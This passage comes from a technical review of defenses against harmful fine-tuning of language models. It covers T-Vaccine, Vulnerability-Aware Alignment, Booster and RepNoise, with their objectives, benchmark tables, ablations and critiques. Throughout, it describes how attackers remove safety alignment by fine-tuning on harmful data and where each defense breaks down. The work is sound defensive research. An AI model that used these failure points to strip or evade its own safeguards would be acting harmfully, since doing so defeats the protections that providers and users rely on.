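| RepNoise | 26.6 | 93.0 | 45.3 |
| Vaccine | 23.8 | 92.0 | 34.3 |
| TAR | 19.2 | 94.2 | 45.5 |
| T-Vaccine | 15.0 | 92.4 | 23.5 |

T-Vaccine fits in the 24 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card, and Liu and colleagues describe it as the first defense that can do this for a model with seven billion weights. It saves memory by freezing some layers, so the computer doesn't have to store their intermediate results and gradients. The shifts account for little of the memory use, since Vaccine needed only half a gigabyte more than ordinary alignment. Liu and colleagues didn't compare T-Vaccine with ordinary alignment on a sampled subset of layers. That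 baseline would presumably save about as much memory, and it would show how much of the safety gain comes from the sampling alone.

The advantage over Vaccine was larger on other tasks. The harmful score fell from 27.5 to 9.6 on AGNEWS and from 34.3 to 18.0 on GSM8K. With Google's small Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 34.1 to 25.6. With Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, ordinary alignment already kept the score at 2.6, which left little room for any defense to improve it.

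The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from these numbers. When Liu and colleagues varied ρ, the harmful score showed no trend: 15.0 at ρ = 3, 19.8 at ρ = 4, 10.6 at ρ = 5 and 16.6 at ρ = 6. The difference between ρ = 4 and ρ = 5 is larger than the gap between T-Vaccine and Vaccine on SST2. If scores vary that much between runs, the memory saving is better established than the safety gain on SST2, although the gaps on AGNEWS and GSM8K are too wide to dismiss as easily.

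These scores are also far lower than those in the original Vaccine experiments. After clean fine-tuning, a model with ordinary alignment scored 1.0 in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 48.6 in the original ones. Both teams used Llama-2-7B, 2,000 alignment examples and the same learning rates, but Liu and colleagues took their examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails and trained on them for 20 epochs. Better alignment data probably lowered the harmful score more than either version of Vaccine did.

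### Vulnerability-Aware Alignment: protecting what the model forgets first

Vaccine and T-Vaccine treat all alignment examples alike. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) examined which examples harmful fine-tuning makes a model forget. They repeatedly tested the model on its alignment prompts during fine-tuning, and called an example "vulnerable" if the model gave a harmful answer at least once where it had originally given a safe one. Forgetting was about twice as common with 10% or 20% harmful data as with none, and the forgotten examples overlapped heavily across harmful ratios and across three user tasks. The model's loss on the vulnerable examples was also more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

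The overlap makes the finding useful because a provider can identify the vulnerable examples before any customer arrives. Chen and colleagues simulated harmful fine-tuning by training an aligned model on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, mixed with 10% harmful data. They then split the alignment dataset according to which examples the model had forgotten. The vulnerable group is smaller. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all the examples, so the larger group dominates the gradients and the model learns the vulnerable examples less securely.

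Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) trains for the worse-off group instead of the average. For each group it uses the objective

(1 − λ) × loss(*w*) + λ × loss(*w* + ε)

Here ε is again a worst-case shift of fixed size, but VAA adds it to the weights, while Vaccine adds its shifts to the representations. The factor λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them when its weights are shifted. Because the early steps mostly skip the second pass, the team estimates that VAA takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary alignment, compared with twice as much for Vaccine. The estimate for VAA seems to leave out the rehearsal run.

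A small sampler picks the group each batch comes from, starting with a probability *q* of one half for each group. After training on a batch, it divides that group's objective by the group's probability to get a reward *r*, multiplies the probability by exp(η*r*), where η is a step size, and rescales both probabilities to sum to one. Suppose η = 0.1 and the sampler draws the vulnerable group when its objective is 1. Then *r* = 1/0.5 = 2, and the group's probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. The sampler therefore draws a group more often when its remaining loss is higher. Dividing by *q* compensates for some groups being drawn less often.

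Chen and colleagues tested VAA on Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful data, and updated all the weights instead of using LoRA to make the attack harsher. On SST2, VAA's harmful score was 20.0, compared with 32.9 for ordinary alignment, 27.7 for Vaccine and 25.9 for Booster. Across SST2, AGNEWS, GSM8K and AlpacaEval, the harmful score averaged 24.8 for VAA, 31.3 for Vaccine and 34.5 for ordinary alignment, and VAA's average task score was slightly higher than the other two. VAA reduced the harmful score least on AlpacaEval, where it was 3.4 points below ordinary alignment. GSM8K is a poor test of usefulness here, because no model in the comparison solved more than 9% of the problems after fine-tuning.

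The grouping also transferred between models. The team used the split they had made with Llama-2 to align Qwen2.5-7B, and after five epochs of attack VAA scored 22.1, compared with 33.1 for ordinary alignment. This suggests that how easily a model forgets an example depends partly on the example itself.

In VAA's ablations, removing the grouping gave a harmful score of 26.4 on SST2, about halfway between ordinary alignment and full VAA, so the weight shifts and the grouping seem to contribute about equally. Randomly swapping 10% of the examples between the groups raised the score only to 21.1. Training on the vulnerable examples alone gave 29.3, and sampling each group at a fixed rate according to its size gave 28.6, both worse than no grouping. Adjusting the sampling during training therefore seems to matter more than showing the model the vulnerable examples more often.

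These experiments also test the original Vaccine independently. On SST2 with 10% harmful data, Vaccine's harmful score was lower than that of ordinary alignment by 7.0 points in Huang and colleagues' tests, 7.2 in Liu and colleagues', 5.2 in Chen and colleagues', and 6.4 in Lu and colleagues' 2026 tests on Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit appears to be real and repeatable, but it is small compared with the ordinary model's harmful score, which ranged from 31 to 68 across the four tests, meaning that the model answered roughly a third to two thirds of malicious requests.

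## How does Booster slow the learning of harmful data?

Unlike Vaccine, Booster uses the provider's harmful dataset to simulate a very small part of the attack at every alignment step. The model can still learn harmful answers afterwards, but it should learn them more slowly. In terms of the four conditions, Booster is meant to provide weak resistance.

### Harmful perturbation

If a batch of a customer's data contains a harmful example, part of the gradient step makes the harmful answer more likely. Huang and colleagues call a gradient descent step on harmful data a "harmful perturbation" and regard it as the root reason that harmful fine-tuning works.

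The evidence is the pair of runs described earlier, in which training on harmful examples alone cut the harmful loss but training on SST2 alone did not. Both runs changed the weights, so changing the weights can't be enough on its own to break the alignment. This explanation is more specific than embedding drift, which grows under any kind of training.

The drop in harmful loss when a model trains on harmful examples is a modest causal finding, since gradient descent lowers that loss by construction. More usefully, the loss also fell on harmful examples the model had never seen, so a provider can simulate the attack with its own harmful examples and hope that the protection carries over to the attacker's.

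The SST2 run gave the team an idea for a second defense, which they left for future work. If benign steps raise the harmful loss slightly, a provider might align the model so that these steps raise it enough to cancel out the harmful steps. But the provider would have to do this before knowing what the customer's benign data looks like.

### The objective

Let *f*(*w*) be the alignment loss and *h*(*w*) the harmful loss of a model with weights *w*. Booster solves

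minimize over *w*: *f*(*w*) + λ × [ *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w*′) ], where *w*′ = *w* − α × ∇*h*(*w*) / ‖∇*h*(*w*)‖

Here ∇*h*(*w*) is the gradient of the harmful loss, and *w*′ is the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. Dividing the gradient by its length leaves only its direction, so the simulated step always has length α, however steep the harmful loss is. The bracket is the drop in harmful loss that this step produces, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that drop. Huang and colleagues use λ = 5 and α = 0.1 by default.

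A more obvious objective would be to keep the harmful loss as high as possible after the simulated step. TAR does something close to this. Huang and colleagues first tried a similar term, but the harmful loss exploded and the model answered every prompt by repeating a single word. The harmful loss has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering such an objective by making the harmful answers ever less likely, until the model can no longer produce sensible text. Booster's bracket contains the difference between two losses, so a high harmful loss doesn't by itself reduce the objective.

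### Three gradients per step

To train on this objective, the computer needs the gradient of the bracket. The first term contributes ∇*h*(*w*). The second is harder because *w* affects *h*(*w*′) both through the starting point of the simulated step and through its direction. By the chain rule,

gradient of the bracket = ∇*h*(*w*) − (∂*w*′/∂*w*)ᵀ ∇*h*(*w*′)

The factor ∂*w*′/∂*w* describes how the end point moves when the starting point moves. It contains the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large to compute for a language model. Huang and colleagues replace the factor with 1, a shortcut they took from meta-learning (training a model so that it behaves well after further training). The update becomes

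new *w* = *w* − η × [ ∇*f*(*w*) + λ × (∇*h*(*w*) − ∇*h*(*w*′)) ]

At each step, Booster draws one batch of alignment examples and one batch of harmful examples. It computes ∇*f*(*w*) on the first batch and ∇*h*(*w*) on the second. Then it moves the weights temporarily to *w*′, recomputes the harmful gradient on the same harmful batch, restores the weights and applies the update. This takes three forward and backward passes instead of one, which accounts for most of the extra alignment time reported earlier. Adding Vaccine's shifts, as Akram and colleagues do, brings the total to four.

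The shortcut loses little accuracy when α is small. The direction of the simulated step always has length 1, so a small change in *w* can rotate it but can't lengthen it, and a small rotation moves the end point sideways. If α is small, the gradient at *w*′ still points almost exactly along the step, and moving perpendicular to a gradient hardly changes the loss. The discarded term therefore shrinks with α², while the terms that remain shrink only with α. The approximation gets worse where the harmful gradient is very short, which is where Booster pushes the model, because a tiny change in the weights there can greatly change the gradient's direction.

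### Flat places, not high ones

For a short step, the change in a loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the distance moved. Applied to the simulated step, this gives

*h*(*w*) − *h*(*w*′) ≈ α × ‖∇*h*(*w*)‖

because the step points directly down the gradient and has length α. To first order, then, Booster adds λα times the length of the harmful gradient to the alignment loss. A short gradient means that the harmful loss is locally flat. Training with Booster looks for weights that give safe answers and lie somewhere flat on the harmful loss, whether the loss there is high or low.

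Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022) used the same penalty outside safety. In *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, they added the gradient's length to the ordinary training loss of image classifiers to help them generalize to new images. They also avoided the Hessian by subtracting two gradients taken one short normalized step apart, but their step raises the loss, whereas Booster's lowers it. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, found that this kind of subtraction takes less computation and also leads to better generalization, so the length of the step can affect the trained model as well as the precision of the approximation.

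A one-weight example shows what the penalty does. Let *h*(*w*) = *w*²/2, so the gradient is *w*, and let α = 0.1. At *w* = 2, the simulated step moves the weight to 1.9, and the harmful loss falls from 2 to 1.805, a drop of 0.195. At *w* = 0.5, the step moves the weight to 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.125 to 0.08, a drop of 0.045. The first-order formula gives drops of 0.2 and 0.05, both 0.005 too high because it ignores the parabola's curvature.

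The penalty at *w* = 0.5 is less than a quarter of its value at *w* = 2, even though the harmful loss is one sixteenth as large, meaning that the model predicts harmful answers much better. Without the alignment loss, Booster's update would move this weight toward zero, where the model has learned the harmful data completely and has nothing left to learn. The alignment loss has to prevent this by requiring safe answers to the same kind of prompts. A real model has billions of weights and can reach other flat regions, such as a plateau where the harmful loss is high, but the penalty doesn't distinguish that plateau from the bottom of the valley, where it is low.

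*Antibody* offers some support for this reading. Its method is designed to find flat regions and is nearly the same as Booster's, with an identical update when λ is constant. At the start of fine-tuning, harmful examples produced smaller gradients in Antibody's aligned model than in an ordinarily aligned one, and smaller gradients than benign examples did. But this was measured on Antibody's model, and Huang and colleagues don't report gradient sizes for Booster.

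### A lower start and a slower fall

The harmful loss during alignment behaves much as the one-weight example would suggest. Huang and colleagues recorded it while they aligned two copies of the model for 10,000 steps:

| | Alignment loss, start | Alignment loss, end | Harmful loss, start | Harmful loss, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 1.284 | 0.013 | 1.582 | 3.920 |
| Booster | 1.284 | 0.019 | 1.582 | 1.736 |

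Both models learned the safe answers almost perfectly. Ordinary alignment also made the harmful answers much less likely, whereas Booster left them nearly as likely as they were in the raw model. If the loss is the usual average over the word pieces in an answer, Booster's loss of 1.736 on harmful answers means each piece typically has a probability of about 18%, compared with 2% after ordinary alignment and 21% before any alignment. The Booster model still refuses, perhaps because the first few words of its answer determine whether it does, but we can't tell from an average.

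When 10% of the user's fine-tuning data was harmful, the ordinarily aligned model's harmful loss, which measures how badly it predicts harmful answers, started high and fell steeply. The Booster model's harmful loss started lower but fell slowly, and by step 2,000 it was clearly higher than the ordinary model's. The loss on unseen harmful examples followed the same pattern. A provider that compared the models' harmful loss only before the attack would therefore have picked the more vulnerable model.

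Huang and colleagues did not plan for Booster's harmful loss to start low. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, they compare it with an imaginary ideal curve of harmful loss under attack and call the gap between the two starting points strange. They conjecture that flattening the harmful loss changes how far training on safe answers carries over to harmful ones. The gradient reading suggests a simpler explanation, although nobody seems to have tested it. When the right word becomes less likely, the gradient from the output layer grows, so a penalty on the gradient also tends to hold the loss down.

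Either way, the structure behind the harmful answers survives in a Booster model. The method is a clear case of optimization obstruction.

### What Booster achieved

In the standard attack on Llama-2-7B, Booster's harmful score was 8.3, compared with 33.7 for ordinary alignment, 28.3 for Vaccine and 32.1 for RepNoise. Huang and colleagues had tuned Vaccine by picking the best of five perturbation intensities. Accuracy on SST2 was about 93% for all four models. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error on a score of 8.3 is less than one point, so the gap is much too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

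Performance on other tasks varied more:

| User task | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster | Task score, ordinary alignment | Task score, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 32.1 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| AGNEWS | 30.7 | 25.2 | 27.3 | 7.1 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K | 23.2 | 10.5 | 23.8 | 9.5 | 16.1 | 18.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.7 | 43.4 | 36.5 | 36.7 | 45.7 | 45.2 |

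The GSM8K row comes from the paper's appendix because the GSM8K column in the main comparison probably has the wrong harmful ratio. Its figures for ordinary alignment and RepNoise are identical to the appendix figures for 5% harmful data. That column gives 14.8 for ordinary alignment, 3.7 for Vaccine and 6.4 for Booster, which would make Vaccine the better defense. At 10% harmful data, Vaccine and Booster are about level on safety, and Booster's model solves more of the mathematics problems.

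Booster's weak result is on AlpacaEval, where it lowered the harmful score by four points, which is less than two standard errors. RepNoise did equally well. Huang and colleagues cite this test as evidence that Booster extends to more complicated tasks, but the safety result suggests that it barely works there. Lisa, which brings safety data into each customer's training run, had a harmful score of 14.3 on the same task but lost about four points in answer quality.

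AlpacaEval differs from the other tasks in two ways, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The user's run lasted 100 epochs over 700 examples, or 7,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for the other tasks. Its requests are also open-ended, so even the benign examples train the model to comply. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment also gained least on AlpacaEval.

On SST2, Booster cut the harmful score of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 64.3 to 11.2 and that of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B from 25.5 to 1.6. Vaccine cut them only to 45.0 and 16.8. Booster's accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary alignment for both models.

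*Antibody* provides an independent check of Booster. It reports that the public data splits behind these experiments overlap between alignment, attack and evaluation, although Huang and colleagues describe the alignment and attack examples as different. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built three separate splits, made 20% of the user's data harmful, and reran the main methods with three random seeds each (one for AlpacaEval). They were proposing a competing method, so they had no incentive to favor Booster.

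In the rerun, Booster still beat ordinary alignment on Llama-2-7B, scoring 14.3 compared with 36.3 on SST2, 15.9 compared with 34.6 on AGNEWS, and 9.1 compared with 23.9 on GSM8K. The gain on AlpacaEval was again tiny, 36.9 compared with 39.5. On SST2, Booster again did well with Qwen2-7B, scoring 4.0 compared with 33.9, but with Gemma-2-9B it only lowered the score from 40.8 to 28.5. Vaccine did worse than ordinary alignment on three of the four tasks with Llama-2-7B, including SST2, where it scored 44.2. The small gain that four other tests found for Vaccine evidently depends on the setup.

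### Tuning and its cliffs

Huang and colleagues also varied λ, α and the number of harmful examples available during alignment, one at a time, and repeated the SST2 attack. They report these harmful scores:

| Setting | Harmful score at each value |
|---|---|
| Penalty weight λ (default 5) | 0.1: 25.6; 20: 5.2; 50: 23.4; 100: 77.2 |
| Simulated step α (default 0.1) | 0: 31.8; 0.01: 4.7; 0.1: 8.3; 0.5: 72.4; 1: 78.0 |
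| Harmful examples (default 5,000) | 5: 65.9; 10: 61.0; 20: 54.0; 50: 5.1; 100: 2.3; 500: 5.0; 5,000: 4.0 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because scores evidently vary by a few points from one run to the next. With α = 0 the penalty vanishes and Booster becomes ordinary alignment, yet it scored 31.8 instead of ordinary alignment's 33.7. The run with 5,000 harmful examples should be identical to the default run, but it scored 4.0 instead of 8.3. The default settings do not have the best scores in the table.

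Large changes to Booster's settings can make the defense fail. It works at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.5 the model answers 72% of malicious requests, about twice as many as with no defense. The same happens with λ = 100 and with 20 or fewer harmful examples.

Under the first-order formula, the penalty is λα times the gradient's length, so λ = 20 with α = 0.1 (a product of 2) should behave much like λ = 5 with α = 0.5 (a product of 2.5). But the first scored 5.2 and the second 72.4, so the failure at α = 0.5 probably comes from the length of the simulated step, not the strength of the penalty.

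Huang and colleagues favour the explanation that a long step stops resembling real fine-tuning. In the one-weight example, suppose that *w* = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The simulated step jumps over the bottom of the valley to −0.3 and raises the harmful loss from 0.02 to 0.045. The penalty is then negative, as if harmful training could not lower the loss, although a real step of 0.1 from the same place would. Zhao and colleagues warn that the step can also be too short, because the two gradients are then nearly identical and their difference becomes imprecise. The table shows no sign of this at α = 0.01, but the protection must disappear somewhere between 0.01 and zero.

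Huang and colleagues explain the results with an oversized λ by arguing that the model can no longer learn the safe answers properly. The one-weight example suggests another possible cause. If the penalty outweighs the alignment loss, the easiest flat place to reach may be the bottom of the valley, where the model gives harmful answers fluently. Something similar could explain the failure with 20 harmful examples. At ten harmful examples a step, the model would train on each one about 5,000 times over 10,000 alignment steps. It could memorize all 20 answers, which would flatten the loss on those examples but leave it steep on the attacker's. Measuring the harmful loss in these runs would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report it.

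A mistuned Booster is more dangerous than ordinary alignment, and the usual quality check won't catch the problem. In the failed runs, SST2 accuracy was 92.7 at α = 0.5 and 93.6 at λ = 100, as good as in the runs that worked. A provider would have to attack every newly aligned model with held-out harmful data before letting customers fine-tune it. It would also do well to avoid settings near the limits of the working range, whose exact positions are unknown because the team tested nothing between α = 0.1 and 0.5, or between 20 and 50 harmful examples.

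Careful tuning doesn't fully solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best λ and α vary by customer task, but the provider aligns the model once and must choose a single pair before seeing those tasks. The paper uses the same pair throughout its comparisons, which is the fair way to test Booster. Li and colleagues criticize Booster's settings on the same grounds as Vaccine's.

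*Antibody* partly solves the problem of choosing λ by recalculating it at every step. Its rule adds more of the penalty when the alignment gradient isn't already flattening the harmful loss, and less when it is. Using this rule in Booster lowered the harmful score on AGNEWS from 15.9 to 9.0 but slightly reduced accuracy. The rule still needs its own strength setting, and it doesn't help with choosing α.

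Because 50 harmful examples suffice, a provider doesn't need to collect thousands of them, but the whole alignment dataset can't necessarily be small. When Nguyen and colleagues cut both the safe and the harmful examples from about 5,000 to 1,000, Booster's harmful score on SST2 rose from 14.3 to 34.1, almost the level of ordinary alignment with the full dataset. In the Booster paper, a run with 500 alignment examples also had a high harmful score, 26.6. A provider probably still needs many safe examples. The 50 harmful examples also came from the same collection as the attacker's data, so defending against a different kind of attack might take more.

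### One simulated step against thousands of real ones

Booster measures how one step of length α changes the harmful loss. The default attack takes 2,000 steps, and the objective does not account for any after the first.

Booster penalizes the drop in harmful loss over one small simulated step, so it can miss a steeper drop farther away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harmful loss falls by 0.1 for every unit the weights travel during the first half unit, and by 2 per unit after that. A simulated step of 0.1 units would lower the loss by 0.01, as would each of the first five real steps of that size. The sixth would lower it by 0.2, twenty times as much.

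Booster applies its penalty 10,000 times during alignment, each time at slightly different weights. But those weights lie on the path toward safe answers, and the attack moves the weights in a different direction. The slow decline in harmful loss over 2,000 steps shows that in practice the flat region extends well beyond a single step. It is unclear why the region extends so far or where it ends. In a run of 5,000 steps, the harmful score reached 50.9.

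*Antibody* points out that even when learning is slow, small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates until safety degrades. One response is to simulate more steps during alignment, as TAR does. Huang later worked on repairing models after fine-tuning. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) evaluated the mainstream defenses that vaccinate a model in advance and called them fragile, because the model could still learn harmful knowledge in a few fine-tuning steps.

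## How does representation noising remove harmful information?

Representation noising, or RepNoise, is meant to erase the structure behind harmful answers, which Booster leaves in place, so that an attacker would have to rebuild it. The defense did well in the main tests by Rosati and colleagues, but the theory behind it has gaps, and their evidence that it erases anything is weak.

### Why safety training leaves harmful capability in place

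A model picks up most of its harmful knowledge during pretraining, and the earlier studies that Rosati and colleagues build on suggest that this knowledge survives safety alignment. In one, researchers disabled parts of a model and found that a small share of its weights carried the safety behaviour. Another found that alignment against toxic text led a model to bypass its toxic representations without replacing them. A third found that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities. Li and colleagues think harmful fine-tuning is so efficient because the attacker only has to remove this wrapper.

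The RepNoise team tested this premise by giving Llama-2-7B-chat extra training on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions and then attacking it. They measured harm as the average output, from 0 to 1, of a classifier for harmful answers. The extra training gave no protection. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples at a low learning rate, the model with extra refusal training scored 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the model without it.

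### Fine-tuning as a path through the loss landscape

The derivation starts from the general question of how likely training is to move a network from weights that solve one task to weights that solve another. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, pictured the possible weights as a landscape whose height is the loss on the new task. Fine-tuning moves downhill on this landscape, with some randomness because each step uses only a small batch of examples. In a harmful fine-tuning attack, the height is the loss on the harmful task, and the path starts at the released weights.

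Their probability of getting from starting weights *w*₀ to target weights *w*\* in a given time has two factors:

probability = exp( [*U*(*w*₀) − *U*(*w*\*)] / 2*D* ) × sum over all paths of exp( −*E* / 2*D* )

*U* is the loss plus a penalty on large weights. *D* measures the randomness, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with larger batches. The first factor is the static part, which depends only on how far the loss falls between the two ends. The second is reachability, which adds up the contributions of all the paths between them. *E* is the difficulty of one path, added up over the time it takes:

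*E* = total of ( ½ × speed² + ½ × gradient length² − *D* × curvature )

A target with a very low loss can still be out of reach if no likely path leads to it.

The formula treats training as continuous movement in tiny steps with uniform random noise, though Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in real networks is not uniform. When they tested the theory on image classifiers, training took longer as they added more wrong labels for the network to memorize.

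Rosati and colleagues simplify the formula further. They drop the randomness, the speed and the curvature, which leaves

probability ≈ exp( *h*(*w*₀) − *h*(*w*\*) ) × sum over all paths of exp( −total gradient length )

where *h* is the harmful loss. They concede that curvature might play a major role and that an accurate estimate would need it. Since the defender controls only *w*₀, the aim is to pick starting weights that make this probability as small as possible.

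### From the path to mutual information

Mutual information, *I*(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let *Z* be the activations (representations) that a harmful text produces inside the model, and *Y* the words of the harmful answer. *I*(*Z*; *Y*) measures how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the answer. Rosati and colleagues define removing information as lowering *I*(*Z*; *Y*) until the activations are no longer enough to predict the answer.

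Their theorem is that the starting weights with the lowest transition probability are the ones that minimize *I*(*X*; *Z*), the information that the activations carry about the input. The argument has three steps:

1. Raising the harmful loss of the released model lowers the transition probability, through both factors.
2. Raising the harmful loss also lowers *I*(*Z*; *Y*).
3. By a standard result, the data processing inequality, *I*(*X*; *Y*) can't exceed *I*(*X*; *Z*). Minimizing *I*(*X*; *Z*) therefore minimizes the information about the answer too, and with it the transition probability.

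The first step has the static factor backwards. In the formula, a higher starting loss makes that factor larger because the loss has further to fall to reach the target. If the target loss is 1, raising the starting loss from 2 to 4 multiplies the factor by e², or about 7.4.

A steeper loss makes the reachability factor smaller, but the static factor offsets this. Along the path that noise-free training would follow, the speed equals the gradient length, so *E* (leaving out curvature) equals the total drop in loss. The static factor contains the same drop with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. The original formula therefore gives no general reason to think that a higher or steeper harmful loss protects a model. Booster is even based on the opposite reasoning, since it looks for weights where the harmful gradient is small.

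The second step comes from *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on making image classifiers that work on authorized kinds of images and fail on others. Its proof requires every label to be equally common and the network's predictions to stay roughly balanced, which is unlike predicting the next word of a text. The step also has a simple counterexample, a classifier that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Its loss is very high, but its output contains complete information about the right answer, which an attacker can recover by swapping the labels.

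The third step gives only an upper limit. If *I*(*X*; *Z*) is 10 bits and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is 2 bits, halving *I*(*X*; *Z*) can leave *I*(*X*; *Y*) unchanged. The limit forces down the information about harmful answers only when *I*(*X*; *Z*) gets very low.

The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works. A different part of Achille and colleagues' theory supports the method better. They estimate that a network takes longer to learn a new task when it must store more extra structure to solve it. A model that still holds the structure behind harmful answers has little left to learn, so actually removing that structure should make an attack take longer.

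### The three-part loss

RepNoise trains the model to minimize

harmless loss + α × noise loss − β × log(harmful loss)

The harmless loss is the model's prediction error on safe answers. Minimizing it preserves the model's ordinary abilities, which the other two terms could destroy.

The harmful loss has a minus sign, so training raises it, which is called gradient ascent. This is meant to reduce what the activations reveal about the harmful answer. Rosati and colleagues take the logarithm of the loss, which weakens its effect on training as it grows, to keep it from dominating the training as a similar term did in the Booster team's first attempt.

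The noise loss pushes the activations for harmful answers towards Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If the activations had the same random distribution for every text, nobody could work out the text from them. Wang and colleagues had given a reason to add such a loss when they warned that raising the loss on unwanted data might change only the classifier at the top of a network and leave the features underneath intact. A little fine-tuning would then restore performance.

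Each training pair consists of a harmful answer and a safe answer to the same harmful question. A mask excludes the question from the noise and ascent terms, because the model must still understand a harmful request to refuse it. Rosati and colleagues compute both terms at every layer. For the ascent term, they feed each layer's activations directly into the model's final word-predicting stage and measure how well those activations predict the harmful answer.

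To measure how far the activations are from noise, RepNoise uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples. In the form that Wang and colleagues give,

MMD = average of *k*(*z*, *z*′) − 2 × average of *k*(*z*, *n*) + average of *k*(*n*, *n*′), where *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²)

Here *z* and *z*′ are activations from harmful text, and *n* and *n*′ are samples of noise. The function *k* is 1 when two points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. Suppose each activation is a single number, with every harmful activation equal to 2 and every noise sample equal to 0. The MMD is then 1 − 2e⁻⁴ + 1, or about 1.96. If training moves the activations to 1, the MMD drops to about 1.26, and at 0 it reaches zero. Real noise is spread out, so the activations have to spread out in the same way. Rosati and colleagues combine several versions of *k* with different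 widths, presumably because a single width works badly when activations have thousands of entries.

The switch to MMD weakens the link to the theory. Activations contain no information about the text if their distribution is the same for each text, but MMD compares the noise with a pool of activations from many texts. If a model assigned every harmful text its own fixed draw from a bell curve, the pool would look exactly like noise, but anyone with the list of assignments could still identify every text.

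### How well did it resist?

The team applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-chat with 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, usually in a single pass, at three learning rates, and scored its answers to 300 unseen questions. In the table, "adversarial loss" is the harmless loss minus the weighted harmful loss, without the noise term. All the models scored 0.05 before the attack.

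| Defense | 0.00003, 1k | 0.00003, 10k | 0.00006, 1k | 0.00006, 10k | 0.00008, 1k | 0.00008, 10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 10) | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

RepNoise was the only defense that worked against all six attacks. Vaccine and adversarial loss helped against the weakest attack but failed almost completely against the stronger ones. As a check on the classifier, GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of the answers after the strongest attack from 1 to 5. The undefended model got 4.27 and the RepNoise model 1.81, compared with 1.23 for the original model before any attack. RepNoise clearly meets the looser of the two standards for immunization but narrowly misses the stricter one, because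 its classifier score after every attack was above the original model's 0.05.

These are best-case results. The defender trained on the same harmful examples that the attacker later used, although a separate run with different BeaverTails examples gave similar scores. The table also comes from one random seed, and other seeds produced weaker defenses. A higher learning rate defeated the defense in the table.

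In the other main test, the attacker trained the model for four epochs on 351 toxic continuations, and Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater, scored its output. At the three learning rates, the undefended model scored 0.40, 0.74 and 0.71, and the model with RepNoise scored 0.00, 0.05 and 0.07. The model with adversarial loss also scored 0.00 at the lowest rate, but 0.77 and 0.78 at the others.

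In tests on other models, very low scores often meant that the attack had wrecked the model's ability to write, as in the group's earlier demonstration. When asked about stealing roadside corn, an attacked Qwen model replied that "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". This still frustrates the attacker, but the model may not have lost its harmful knowledge.

The defense also depends on the model already having safety training. On plain Llama-2-7B, RepNoise lowered the harm score from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack, but attacks raised it to between 0.63 and 0.73, almost the level of the undefended model. This probably explains much of RepNoise's poor results in the Booster comparison, which used the same plain model.

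Without the noise term in its loss, RepNoise scored 0.08 against the weakest attack and 0.71 against the strongest. With noise but no ascent term, it scored 0.77 and 0.74, which was worse than no defense. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem, in which lowering *I*(*X*; *Z*), the purpose of the noise, should be enough. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise alone may remove irrelevant detail and leave more compact representations, which are easier to learn from. If so, reducing the information in the activations can help the attacker.

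The weight given to each term is also unclear. The main equation weights the noise term by α and the ascent term by β, but the published algorithm does the reverse, and the appendices use both conventions. The BeaverTails run used α = 1 and β = 0.001, so one term had a thousand times the weight of the other, but the paper doesn't make clear which.

### Where in the network does the defense work?

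Rosati and colleagues attribute the resistance to depth, meaning that RepNoise changes harmful representations in every layer and not just near the output. To test this, they froze some of the model's 32 layers while training the defense, so that those layers kept their original weights, and then attacked the result:

| Layers frozen during the defense | 0.00003, 1k | 0.00003, 10k | 0.00006, 1k |
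|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing the first layers removed the defense, while freezing the last twelve made almost no difference. However, freezing only the last layer let the second attack succeed, even though freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last one, did not. This inconsistency is most likely due to chance variation between runs, so small differences in the table may mean little. The effect of freezing the early layers is much too large and consistent to be explained by chance.

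The experiment shows that RepNoise has to change the early layers. Li and colleagues conclude that eliminating harmful information must begin there. This is a stronger claim than the experiment supports, because a defense could also need to change the early layers to make training difficult.

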